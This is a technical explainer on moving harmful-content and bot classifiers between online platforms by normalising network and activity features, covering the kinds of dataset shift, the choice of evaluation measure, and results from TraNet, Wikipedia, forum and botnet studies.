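# Transferring harmful-content classifiers between platforms by normalising features, and when the transfer fails

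## What changes when a harmful-content classifier moves to another platform?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates how likely a post or account on an online platform is to be harmful. A harmful post may contain hate speech, and a harmful account may be a bot (an automated account), a troll or part of a covert influence operation. Developers have people label posts or accounts as harmful or benign, then use a machine-learning algorithm to fit a rule that separates the two groups. The platform that supplied the labelled examples is the source platform. Operators often want to use the classifier on a different one, the target platform, where the audience, network size and posting habits differ.

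Classifiers usually become less accurate when they move to another platform. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that studies of hate-speech classifiers have consistently found this. The drop occurs partly because a model can rely on particular slurs or group names and miss hatred that people elsewhere word differently. One remedy is to rescale each platform's features against that platform's own distribution, so that a single classifier can serve both. Whether this helps depends on what differs between the platforms.

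### From a post to a decision

A classifier works on features, which are numerical measurements of a post or account. The simplest account features are behaviour counts, such as posts per day or the share of posts that are replies. Others describe the account's position in the network. *Understanding Social Networks using Transfer Learning* (Sun, Staab and Kunegis, 2019) describes each user by their number of connections (total, incoming and outgoing), local clustering coefficient (the extent to which a user's contacts also know one another) and PageRank (a measure of centrality that rises when well-connected users link to the account). It then averages these values over the user's neighbours, five times in succession, so that the features also describe the account's surroundings. Every network has this kind of structure, whereas details such as location or message contents tend to be specific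 to one platform.

For text, the features are usually the coordinates of an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a post. Posts with similar content are meant to have embeddings that lie close together.

A harmful-content classifier outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more harmful. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, roughly how likely a rude or unreasonable comment is to drive someone out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 241 papers that use or study the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

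The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any item that scores above it. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for news sites' comment sections, by default rejects any comment with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.8. A plugin for the forum software Discourse can instead ask writers whether they are sure they want to post. A lower threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more innocent ones. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike the mix on a real forum, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a forum comment is toxic.

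### Why platforms borrow classifiers

A new platform has few labelled examples, and collecting more is expensive because harm is rare. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, all posted on one day in September 2022, and three trained annotators labelled every tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, so 60,000 individual judgements yielded about 140 hateful examples in a typical sample. In Kenya, where the share was 0.2%, they yielded about 40. A small platform would have to pay for this labelling before catching anything, and would still have few hateful examples for training a classifier.

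Platforms already commonly share safety tools. The non-profit ROOST gives open-source software to platforms of every size, and Bluesky, Discord and Matrix all use its rules engine. Patterns of abuse may also carry over between platforms. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* covers eight platforms and 34 years, starting with Usenet, and finds that toxic conversations develop in much the same way throughout. This similarity does not guarantee that a classifier will transfer. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) observes that many studies train and test on only one platform, so it remains unclear how well their classifiers would work on another.

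An operator can also skip the trained classifier and give a language model the platform's written policy. Tonneau and colleagues tried this with two small language models from 2024, and trained classifiers beat them in almost every comparison. In October 2026 the company Musubi released a newer open-weight model, PolicyLM-1.7B, which applies a plain-English policy to a post in under 50 milliseconds without training for the task, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*.

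### Twenty friends in a classroom

Sun and colleagues illustrate the basic difficulty with friend counts. Someone with 20 friends may well be influential in a classroom's friendship network but is far from it on Facebook. A rule fitted to the classroom, under which 20 friends signals influence, would label a great many ordinary Facebook users as influential.

Suppose each network instead records the share of its members who have fewer friends than a given user. The classroom user now stands near the top and the Facebook user near the bottom, and one rule can fit both. The same reasoning applies to bots and trolls, since forty posts a day is far more unusual on a quiet hobby forum than in a live chat. But this assumes that an account's standing relative to its neighbours is what matters. A relative measure can mislead where the absolute number matters or where the neighbours themselves are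 unusual.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for the features of an item and Y for its label, 1 if harmful and 0 if benign. Each platform has a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of meeting an item with given features and a given label. It factorises in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

In the factorisation P(X)P(Y | X), P(X) describes how common each combination of features is, and P(Y | X) is the probability that an item with those features is harmful. In P(Y)P(X | Y), P(Y) gives the base rate, which is the share of items on the platform that are harmful. The class-conditional distribution P(X | Y) describes how features are distributed among harmful items only, or among benign items only. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) uses these factors to classify the ways two datasets can differ.

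| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example from moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each combination of features occurs | The probability of harm, given the features | Members argue about football instead of politics, but any given comment is as likely to be abusive on either platform |
| Label shift | The base rate | The features of harmful items, and those of benign items | Bots run 2% of accounts on the source and 10% on the target, and behave identically on both |
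| Concept shift | The relation between features and label | In the strict definition, how often each combination of features occurs | A word is a slur on the source and a friendly greeting among members of the target |

The classroom case shows that the kind of shift depends partly on the choice of features. It is a concept shift if the feature is raw friend count, because a person with 20 friends is influential in one network and obscure in the other. Using relative standing instead removes this conflict. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) makes the related point that concept shift can arise when people define a class, such as "influential", relative to a frame of reference.

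Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse, because P(Y | X) moves in both. González and colleagues concede that it seems sensible, at first glance, to expect P(Y | X) to hold still under label shift, since harmful and benign items look as they always did. Bayes' rule shows otherwise. For an item with given features,

odds of harm on target = odds of harm on source × (base-rate odds on target ÷ base-rate odds on source)

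Under label shift, a post with a 90% probability of being harmful in a collection that is half harmful has a probability of about 8% on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful. Label shift multiplies every item's odds by the same factor, so their order from most to least suspicious stays the same. Concept shift can change that order, because it can make some items more suspicious and others less. González and colleagues consider it the hardest kind of shift for any trained model, and expect that fixing it will require new labelled examples.

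The term "label shift" is used for two different changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses it for a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) fixed, which the table above calls concept shift. Its example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The technical meaning of label shift is a changed base rate with fixed class-conditional distributions, as Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) define it in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. González and colleagues call this prior probability shift. A platform that borrows a classifier can face either problem, and the remedies differ, so the two need separate names.

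To judge which kind of shift to expect, an operator can consider whether the label causes the features. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when it does, as when a disease causes symptoms. By that reasoning, label shift suits bot detection, since automation produces the high posting rate. Hate speech is less clear. An annotator chooses the label after reading the words, so covariate shift is a natural first guess, at least where both platforms apply the same definition of hate speech.

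Real pairs of platforms rarely show only one kind of shift. Base rates do seem to vary. *What is Gab?* (2018) found that hate words were 2.4 times as common on Gab, a network that welcomed users banned elsewhere, as on Twitter. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* reports that after Reddit banned two communities, the average share of toxic comments was higher in their successors on the site Voat, at 30% against 21% in one case and 36% against 29% in the other. Both papers applied the same word list or classifier to every platform they compared, so they assume there is no concept shift. *HateDay* avoids this assumption by using human labels, and it found that the class-conditional distributions changed along with the base rate. In India, 1.7% of the sampled tweets were hateful and 41% of that hate was religious, while in Kenya 0.2% were hateful and none of the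 hate was religious.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Studies of transfer often report recall, precision and F1, which all require a threshold and react differently to these shifts. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

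AUC does not depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so adding more benign posts of the same sort does not change it. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. AUC is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of benign items flagged) at every possible threshold. Only the order of the scores matters, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUC unchanged.

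Precision behaves quite differently, because it pools flags from both classes. Writing b for the base rate,

precision = recall × b ÷ (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

When harm is rare, false positives dominate the denominator of precision, which lowers precision and therefore F1. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reports precision and recall of about 82% on a test set with equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets, but warns that in real life there will likely be thousands of safe tweets for each hateful one. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 18%. With a thousand safe tweets per hateful one, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct, even though the classifier and its AUC are unchanged. In a simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024),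 precision fell from 0.87 to 0.39 when positives went from one in ten to one in a hundred, with the same recall and false positive rate.

Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, falls when hateful content is rarer, even if the classifier ranks posts equally well. Tonneau and colleagues report an average of 40% on academic hate-speech datasets and 9.4% on their representative tweets. Part of that drop comes from rarity alone, and part from poor ranking of everyday content. Offensive but not hateful tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. We can't tell from the two percentages how much each cause contributed.

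Researchers disagree about which measure suits rare harms. A common recommendation is to use precision-based curves, because AUC is said to overstate a classifier's performance when positives are scarce. Richardson and colleagues reject this because AUC stays constant as positives become scarcer, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that whether a measure should depend on the base rate varies with the context. Both measures are useful for a transferred classifier. AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks content, while precision measures how much of the moderators' queue is actually harmful.

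A change in the base rate doesn't affect AUC as long as harmful items and benign items each look the same as they did on the source platform. This holds under pure label shift, where only the base rate changes, but precision at the old threshold still changes. If ordinary members of the target platform swear more than those of the source, the classifier gives benign posts higher scores, and AUC can fall even though the base rate is the same.

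## How does per-platform normalisation put features on one scale?

Per-platform normalisation replaces each raw measurement with a number that shows where it falls among measurements from the same platform. Forty posts a day might become 0.99 on a quiet forum, because 99% of members post less, and 0.5 in a busy chat. Developers pick a formula for each feature, calculate its constants separately for each platform and train the classifier on the results. The rescaled features form a shared feature space, in which accounts from a small forum and a large network can have the same coordinates.

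A well-documented example is TraNet, which Sun, Kunegis and Staab published with its code. It grew out of their 2016 paper, *Predicting User Roles in Social Networks using Transfer Learning with Feature Transformation*, in which they trained classifiers to find administrators and bots among Wikipedia users, using only the record of who had written on whose talk page. Each of 28 language editions formed its own network, so they could train a classifier on one and test it on another.

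### From a network to 30 features

Both versions begin with the same five base features: degree, indegree and outdegree (total, incoming and outgoing links), local clustering coefficient and PageRank. The developers then rescale all of these except the local clustering coefficient, which is already a proportion between 0 and 1. They use a different formula for degree than for PageRank.

Next come the five rounds of averaging over neighbours. In the first round, each account receives five new features, which are the averages of its neighbours' rescaled base features. In the second round it receives the averages of its neighbours' first-round averages, and so on. If N(u) is the set of accounts linked to account u, the value of a feature after round i is

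fᵢ(u) = sum of fᵢ₋₁(v) over all v in N(u) ÷ number of accounts in N(u)

This step ignores the direction of links and counts two users as neighbours once, even if they exchange a hundred messages. Five rounds add 25 averages to the original five features, for a total of 30.

More rounds of averaging would add little. Sun and colleagues found that, in most of the networks they examined, each new average had a correlation above 0.9 with an existing feature by the fifth round. Repeating the averaging indefinitely would generally give every account in a connected network the same value, so the feature could not tell accounts apart.

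Finally, the developers train a random forest on the source platform's labelled accounts. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts accounts by a series of comparisons, such as whether rescaled degree exceeds 30. The forest gives each account a probability for each label.

TraNet trains without data from the target platform. Other methods for this kind of transfer often need some unlabelled target data during training to fit the two platforms to each other, whereas TraNet fits each platform to a common scale that its developers choose in advance. They can therefore save the trained forest and apply it years later to a network that did not exist when they trained it. That network's operator needs no labels, but does need the network's full list of links to compute the features and their constants. On a young platform, those constants will change as people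 join, so an account's rescaled features can change even if the account does nothing new.

### Min-max scaling, z-scores and quantiles

The table compares TraNet's two formulas with the standard alternatives. In each formula, x is the raw value, x′ is the rescaled value, and every constant comes from a single platform.

| Transformation | Formula for x′ | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
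| Min-max | (x − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) | Order and relative spacing | The lowest and highest values |
| Z-score | (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation | Order and relative spacing | The average and the spread |
| Quantile | Share of accounts with a value below x | Order | All spacing |
| Power law | (x ÷ x_min)^(α − 1) | Order, and relative spacing on a logarithmic scale | The lowest value and how quickly high values become rare |
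| Normalised PageRank | PageRank ÷ its theoretical lower bound | Order and ratios | The size of the network |

Min-max scaling rescales every value to the range from 0 to 1. In an example from *Preprocessing data*, part of the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the values 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0.33 and 0. The gap between the first two values is still twice the gap between the last two. The weakness of this method is that the lowest and highest values alone set the scale. Suppose the most popular account has 10 million followers on one platform and 10,000 on another. Someone with 1,000 followers then scores 0.0001 on the first and 0.1 on the second, even if ordinary members of the two platforms have similar followings.

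In *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, RV, Lemaitre and Unterthiner rescaled Californian housing data in which most districts average fewer than six people per home, but a few report more than 1,200. Because of those outliers, min-max scaling packed all the ordinary districts between 0 and 0.005.

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies from the mean. If members of a hobby forum average 4 posts a day with a standard deviation of 6, then 40 posts a day has a z-score of 6. In a chat where members average 40 posts a day, it has a z-score of 0. Every account affects the mean and standard deviation, but extreme accounts still affect them too much. In the housing data, most z-scores for occupancy fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while most for income fell between −2 and 4. RV and colleagues got similar ranges for both features by replacing the mean with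 the median and the standard deviation with the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

A z-score is equally rare on two platforms only if the feature's distribution has the same shape on both. About 2% of values in a bell curve lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, compared with 5% in an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. Social media activity is usually lopsided, and more so on some platforms than others.

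The quantile transformation solves this by replacing each account's value with the share of accounts that have a lower value. In an example from Sun and colleagues, five accounts with the values [1, 0, 1, 5, 2] receive the quantiles [0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6]. The account with a value of 2 gets 0.6 because three of the five accounts have lower values. But the values [1, 0, 1, 5, 4] produce the same quantiles, so the classifier receives identical numbers for both networks even though the top account leads the second by 3 in one and by 1 in the other.

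That loss could matter a lot for moderation, since the most extreme accounts are often the suspicious ones. On a platform of a million accounts, the hundred most active all have quantiles above 0.9998, whether they post slightly more than the rest or a thousand times more. In scikit-learn's version, a new account that is busier than any in the original data receives a 1, the same value as the busiest original account. Sun and colleagues blame this loss of information for their poor results with quantiles, and they designed the power-law transformation to avoid it.

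### The power-law transformation

In many social networks, most accounts have a few links and a small number have thousands. This pattern often approximately follows a power law, in which the probability that an account has x links (its degree) is proportional to x^(−α), starting from a minimum x_min. Highly connected accounts are rarer when α is larger. *It's Who You Know* (Henderson, Gallagher and colleagues, 2011) puts α between 2 and 3 for typical real networks. A theoretical power law in that range has infinite variance, so the standard deviation of a sample tends to keep growing as the sample does. Z-scores divide by the standard deviation, which makes them a poor choice for degree.

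Sun and colleagues convert every platform's power law into the same one, with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1. They do this by matching cumulative probabilities. On the original platform, the share of accounts with degree x or more is

(x ÷ x_min)^(−(α − 1))

Under the common power law, the share of accounts with a value of x′ or more is simply 1 ÷ x′. Setting the two shares equal and solving for x′ gives

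x′ = (x ÷ x_min)^(α − 1)

The smallest degree is usually 1, and the formula then becomes x′ = d^(α − 1), where d is the degree.

On a source platform with α = 2.5, an account with 10 links gets a normalised value of 10^1.5, or 31.6. On a target platform with α = 3, the same number of links gets 10², or 100, because well-connected accounts are rarer there. A value of 31.6 on the target platform corresponds to about 5.6 links, since 5.6² is roughly 31.6. The formula treats the number of links as continuous, so in practice the equivalent lies between an account with five links and one with six.

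The same normalised value means an equally rare link count on either platform, because the share of accounts at or above x′ is 1 ÷ x′. For example, about one account in 32 has a normalised value of 31.6 or higher.

If the power law fits perfectly, an account at quantile q has x′ = 1 ÷ (1 − q). Quantiles of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, which spreads out the top accounts instead of crowding them just below 1. Real networks never fit perfectly, so the formula preserves some detail that quantiles lose. With α = 2.5, for example, degrees of 2 and 4 become 2.8 and 8, whatever the other accounts' degrees are.

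Sun and colleagues plot the degree distributions of the German and French Wikipedia networks, which form two separate curves before the transformation and overlap afterwards. The transformation depends on the fitted curve, so where a platform departs from a power law, equal outputs are no longer equally rare. The effect of an error in α also grows with degree. For an account with 1,000 links, using 2.6 instead of 2.5 doubles the result. Indegree and outdegree can be zero, which a power law does not allow, so the researchers transform only the range of values that follows one well.

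### PageRank and the size of the network

PageRank needs a different correction. It is based on a model of a surfer who usually follows a random link from the current account and occasionally jumps to any account in the network. An account's PageRank is the long-run probability that the surfer is there. These probabilities add up to 1 across the network, so their average shrinks as the network grows.

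Berberich, Bedathur and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, proposed the remedy that TraNet uses. They divide each score by the lowest score that the network allows, which belongs to an account with no incoming links. Let n be the number of accounts, ε the probability of a random jump, and S the total PageRank of accounts with no outgoing links, from which the surfer always has to jump. The lower bound is

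r_low = (ε + (1 − ε) · S) ÷ n

An account's normalised PageRank is how many times more likely the surfer is to visit it than to visit an account of the least possible importance. In the researchers' example, a small network gains two new members that nobody links to. The PageRank of one existing member falls from 0.2920 to 0.2186, although that member's position has not changed. Its normalised score is 1.7391 both before and after the new members join, and the new members each score 1.

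Berberich and colleagues also prove that this stability is general. Adding or removing a link changes only the normalised scores of accounts that a surfer could reach from the link's starting point. As with the power-law formula, normalising one network's scores requires no knowledge of the other network.

However, dividing by the lower bound removes only the effect of network size, so the distribution of PageRank can still differ between networks. A score of 5 could put an account in the top 1% of one network and the top 10% of another. In TraNet's shared feature space, a given degree value is equally rare on every network, but a given PageRank value may not be.

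### Bins and neighbourhoods

TraNet's idea of averaging over neighbours comes from ReFeX (Henderson et al., 2011). ReFeX starts from each account's links and the links among its contacts, then repeatedly takes means and sums over neighbours. The number of features grows exponentially, so ReFeX has to discard redundant ones.

ReFeX converts each feature to a rank-based scale called vertical logarithmic binning. The half of accounts with the lowest values get a 0, the lower half of the rest get a 1, the lower half of those remaining get a 2, and so on. Among 1,000 accounts with no ties, 500 would get a 0, 250 a 1 and 125 a 2. ReFeX then groups features whose bin numbers nearly match for every account and keeps one from each group.

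An account's bin number is roughly the base-2 logarithm of its power-law value x′, rounded down, so the account with a value of 31.6 belongs in bin 4. Both scales draw finer distinctions among highly active accounts than among quiet ones. Henderson and colleagues consider this reasonable because an active account provides more evidence. The drawback is that a new troll account with three posts would probably share bin 0 with half the platform.

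*Digraphwave* (2022), which presents a rival method to ReFeX, reports that ReFeX has no official implementation online and that the unofficial ones all prune features differently. This makes it hard to compare other methods against ReFeX.

Another approach compares an account only with its neighbours. Abou Daya, Salahuddin and colleagues (2019) use it in *A Graph-Based Machine Learning Approach for Bot Detection* to find bots, which here means infected computers, not social media accounts. They divide each of a computer's features, such as how many others contact it or how much data it sends, by the average for computers within a chosen number of links. This left fewer harmless computers for the second stage of their system to examine.

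An example from Abou Daya and colleagues shows that this division can leave relative differences unchanged. In one layout, four machines contact a computer directly, so its indegree is 4. In another, a gateway relays some of the traffic, so only two machines contact it directly and its indegree is 2. After normalisation the figures are 1.6 and 0.8, so the first is still double the second. Abou Daya and colleagues present this as making the change of layout less severe, which is true of the absolute difference but not of the ratio. A further risk on a social platform is that bots that mostly follow one another would look average beside their neighbours.

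Chenebaux (2026) argues that network-wide constants can give identical neighbourhoods different coordinates in two networks, and proposes *RoleWalk* as an alternative that uses none. RoleWalk simulates a short random walk from each account, three steps by default, and records how widely the walk spreads and how far from the start it gets. Only links within a few steps can influence the result, so the size of the network doesn't affect it.

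If the friendships around the person with 20 friends looked the same in a classroom and on Facebook, RoleWalk would give that person the same coordinates in both, while TraNet would place them far apart. The choice between them depends on whether the label reflects an account's immediate surroundings or its standing on the whole platform. Chenebaux tested RoleWalk by predicting how central each point is in artificial networks four times larger than the training network. Its average rank correlation with the true values was 0.81, slightly better than the 0.79 for ReFeX features. But between real airport networks, where the labels sort airports into four groups by how busy they are, a plain count of connections transferred better than RoleWalk or any similar method.

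### What rescaling cannot change

Within a platform, min-max scaling, z-scores, quantiles and the power-law formula are all strictly increasing, so a higher raw value always produces a higher rescaled value. The one exception is that quantiles turn all new values below the original range into 0 and all those above it into 1. Normalised PageRank is also strictly increasing, since it divides every score in the network by the same positive number.

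None of these transformations can therefore change how a single feature ranks the accounts on a platform. If g is strictly increasing, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b. AUC depends only on such comparisons, so it does not change either. For example, if posting rate has an AUC of 0.8 for detecting bots on the target platform, it keeps that AUC after any of these transformations. The same is true if bots there post less than people and the AUC is 0.3.

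Normalisation can still help, because a classifier does more than rank accounts by one feature. First, normalisation changes where a learned cut-off falls on the target. Without it, a decision tree that separates source accounts at 10 links would use the same cut-off on the target, where one account in 100 has that many. On the power-law scale from the earlier example, the cut-off is 31.6 for both platforms, which on the target separates accounts with six or more links from the rest.

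Decision trees make this effect easy to isolate. RV and colleagues note that trees are robust to any scaling of the data, because a tree can divide its training accounts into the same groups on any scale. Rescaling the base features therefore does almost nothing for a random forest on the source platform. It helps when the forest is applied to a second platform with different constants.

Rescaling can also change how accounts rank when a classifier adds several features together. Suppose one account makes 30 posts a day and has 100 followers, while another makes 10 posts a day and has 200 followers. Adding the raw numbers gives the first account 130 and the second 210, so the second ranks higher. If the standard deviations are 5 posts a day and 100 followers, dividing by them gives the first account 6 + 1 = 7 and the second 2 + 2 = 4. The first account now ranks higher, although the accounts'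 order on each separate feature is unchanged.

The ranking of accounts by their neighbour averages in TraNet can reverse in the same way, because the method transforms degrees before averaging them. If one account's two neighbours have degrees of 1 and 9, and another's both have a degree of 6, the averages are 5 and 6. With α = 3, the transformation squares each degree, and the averages become 41 and 36.

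Abou Daya and colleagues divide each account's feature value by the average among its neighbours. Because each account has its own divisor, this can change the order of accounts even on a single base feature. For example, an account with 30 links whose neighbours average 60 scores 0.5, while one with 10 links whose neighbours average 5 scores 2.

### Equal rank as equal evidence

Any method that matches accounts by rank assumes that an account at the 97th percentile of one platform is as suspicious as an account at the 97th percentile of another, if their other features also match. The rescaling formulas cannot check this assumption because they never use the labels.

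Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, state the assumption formally for a related family of methods. They suppose that some transformation T converts source features into target features, and that

P_source(Y | x) = P_target(Y | T(x))

In the degree example, T turns 10 links into 5.6, so the equation means that an account with 10 links on the source is as likely to be harmful as one with 5.6 links on the target. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives the same condition as the basis for using optimal transport, which looks for the T that changes the data as little as possible. For one continuous feature, with squared distance as the measure of change, the best T matches quantiles. Per-platform quantile normalisation is therefore a simple case of optimal transport.

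Courty and colleagues had in mind changes such as different lighting in photographs or a drifting sensor, where a physical process alters the measurements but not the objects. Moderation has some close parallels. One would be a platform that records every edit as a post, so that all its accounts show three times as many posts. All the formulas for activity counts above undo this difference exactly. They also do so if a livelier culture makes every account, bots included, post three times as often.

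The assumption is much less plausible when the absolute number is itself the evidence. An account that posts every minute makes 1,440 posts a day, which no person could keep up on any platform. That rate might be at the 95th percentile on a site full of automated news feeds, while the 95th percentile on a hobby forum might be six posts a day. Quantile normalisation would then give that account the same value as a hobbyist who posts six times a day.

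Rank also depends on the reference population, the set of accounts used to compute the statistics. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 active users, and the two groups behave identically, but the second platform has also kept 9,000 abandoned accounts. A typical active user is at the 50th percentile on the first platform and the 95th on the second. The second platform's operator could remove this discrepancy by excluding the abandoned accounts.

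Rescaling each feature separately does not align combinations of features. The busiest accounts may have the most followers on one platform and very few on another. Quantile normalisation gives posting rate the same distribution on both platforms, and does the same for follower count. But accounts near the top on both features are still common on the first platform and almost absent from the second, so a rule that relies on the combination may match few accounts there.

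## Does normalisation help classifiers of accounts?

Normalisation has usually helped when researchers compared it directly with raw features, with average gains in AUC of about 1% to 11%. The classifiers in those experiments identified trusted users, administrators and openly declared bots. There is less evidence on accounts that do harm, and it is less favourable.

### Trusted users in a company's forum

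Sun and colleagues tested TraNet on the ARIS Community, an online forum of the German company Software AG. They linked its 4,216 users, 885 of whom had a "trusted" label, by their comments on one another's posts. The researchers trained one classifier on Slashdot, a technology news site where 79,120 users had marked one another as friends or foes. They trained another on Epinions, a product review site where 131,828 users had declared whom they trusted or distrusted.

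TraNet was compared with raw features and with two older transfer methods, singular value decomposition (SVD) and TrAdaBoost. SVD replaces the original features with combinations of them. TrAdaBoost gives less weight to source examples that conflict with the target platform, so it needs some target labels. The table gives the AUC for finding trusted ARIS users.

| Method | Trained on Slashdot | Trained on Epinions |
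|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.763 | 0.676 |
| SVD | 0.609 | 0.686 |
| TrAdaBoost | 0.670 | 0.689 |
| TraNet | 0.826 | 0.750 |

A classifier trained on part of ARIS and tested on the rest reached 0.859. TraNet therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between raw transfer and local training when the source was Slashdot, and about two fifths when it was Epinions. The choice of source mattered as much as normalisation, since raw features from Slashdot did slightly better than normalised features from Epinions.

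The source labels make these results harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues had no human judgements of which Slashdot and Epinions users were trustworthy, so they computed the labels with EigenTrust, an algorithm that rates an account highly when other highly rated accounts trust it. PageRank, one of the classifier's features, works in much the same way. The classifier may have learned mainly to recognise prominent accounts, which also tend to be trusted in ARIS. If so, it would be of little use against trolls, who can be prominent too.

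### Administrators and bots on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiments are much larger. In 2016 Sun and colleagues applied the classifier from each of the 28 language editions to the other 27, for a total of 756 source-target pairs. They did this once for administrators and once for bots. Using the power-law formula for degrees together with normalised PageRank raised the average AUC by about 1% for administrators and 6% for bots. Each transformation also helped on its own, but the quantile transformation brought no improvement for either role.

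Surprisingly, classifiers for administrators in the 2016 study did better, on average, when they used raw features from another edition than when they were trained on the target edition itself. Sun and colleagues suggest that this was because the local classifiers learned from only part of their edition's data. Some editions also have very few administrators to learn from, and this kind of shortage is what leads operators to borrow a classifier.

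The researchers later repeated the administrator test on the 14 editions with at least 25 administrators each, which gave 182 pairs of editions. TraNet averaged an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.997 for local training and roughly 0.97 for raw features. SVD averaged 0.782 and TrAdaBoost 0.605, both far worse than raw features. Raw features left little room for improvement, but TraNet still reduced the error rate from about 3% to 1.8%, measured as the share of user-administrator pairs in which the ordinary user outscores the administrator.

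Raw features probably transferred well because the editions have much in common. They run on the same software, a talk page message has the same function in each, and administrators are likely to write to far more people than ordinary users. A cut-off learned on one edition can then work on another even if it is somewhat too high or too low. Two commercial platforms with different rules and audiences would be a harder test.

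Bots were hard to find even with local training, which left more room for improvement. But Wikipedia's bots are unlike the ones moderators usually look for. An administrator labels each bot account, and each bot has specific tasks, so its operator has no reason to disguise it. Someone running a covert network, however, can make its accounts post and reply at ordinary rates, and the 6% gain may not carry over to those accounts.

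These experiments also do not address how to choose a threshold. Bots made up 0.0027% of users in one edition and 5.97% in another, a more than 2,000-fold difference, but AUC does not depend on base rates. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of other users in both editions. About half of its flags would be correct in the edition with the highest share of bots, and about one in 2,000 in the edition with the lowest. Sun and colleagues report only AUC, so a threshold could be useless on some of the targets even if the average AUC is high.

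### Banned users

In the 2016 study, the data closest to harmful accounts came from Boards.ie, one of Ireland's largest forums. Of its 66,931 users, 9,420 (14.1%) were banned. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise banned users from who had commented on whose posts, then applied it to ARIS.

ARIS had no list of banned users, so the researchers could check the result only indirectly. They assumed that trusted users are rarely the kind of users who get banned. If the classifier worked, the accounts it scored as most likely to be banned should include few trusted users. The trusted share was indeed low among the highest-scoring accounts. As the researchers included accounts with lower scores, it rose towards the forum's average, which they put at 40%.

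This is weak evidence that the classifier can find abusive users. A classifier that gave high scores to all newcomers would probably pass the same test, because few newcomers have had time to earn trust. Sun and colleagues also give no results for raw features here, so the test cannot show whether normalisation helped.

### Infected computers

Botnet detection deals with real harm, although it classifies computers rather than accounts. Abou Daya and colleagues combined traffic records from 12 networks, covering about three million computers, of which 25 were infected. They divide each of a computer's features by the average for its neighbours. The first stage of their system groups similar computers and dismisses the largest group as harmless, and the second stage examines the rest. A good first stage leaves few computers to examine but keeps the infected ones among them.

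The researchers ran the first stage with and without normalisation, and varied how many groups it could form. The table shows some of the results.

| Maximum number of groups | Infected computers kept, normalised | Infected computers kept, raw | Computers left to examine, normalised | Computers left to examine, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 14 | 1,709 | 4,207 |
| 81 | 23 | 15 | 3,524 | 6,721 |
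| 100 | 23 | 22 | 3,675 | 8,465 |
| 144 | 24 | 24 | 27,591 | 20,780 |

Abou Daya and colleagues emphasise the result for 81 groups, where normalisation raised the share of infected computers kept from 60% to 92%. With the 100 groups they chose for their final system, normalisation kept only one more infected computer but cut the number left to examine by more than half. The advantage depends on the number of groups. With 64, raw features kept more infected computers but left more computers to examine. With 144, both versions kept the same number of infected computers, and raw features left fewer computers to examine.

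This comparison measures how well normalisation lets one system learn from several networks at once. To test the system on a new network, the researchers held out a thirteenth set of records with 10 infected computers among 366,881. The complete system found all 10 and raised one false alarm. They did not run the complete system on raw features, and two of the training networks contained the same malware as the test network. We therefore can't tell how much of this success is due to normalisation.

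### Predicting how far something spreads

Normalised network features can also help estimate how far a rumour or virus would spread from a given account. Mežnar, Lavrač and Škrlj (2021), in *Transfer Learning for Node Regression Applied to Spreading Prediction*, simulated ten epidemics from every member of five networks, which ranged from 889 to 12,008 members. They trained a model on each network to predict the peak share of members infected, using normalised centrality measures such as degree and PageRank.

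A model trained on one network and applied to another mostly had between one and three times the error of a model trained on the target network. In one case, the transferred model did better. It was trained on a network of public figures on Facebook and beat a model trained locally on a small network of Wikipedia votes, probably because the two networks have a similar structure and the Facebook one provided more training data.

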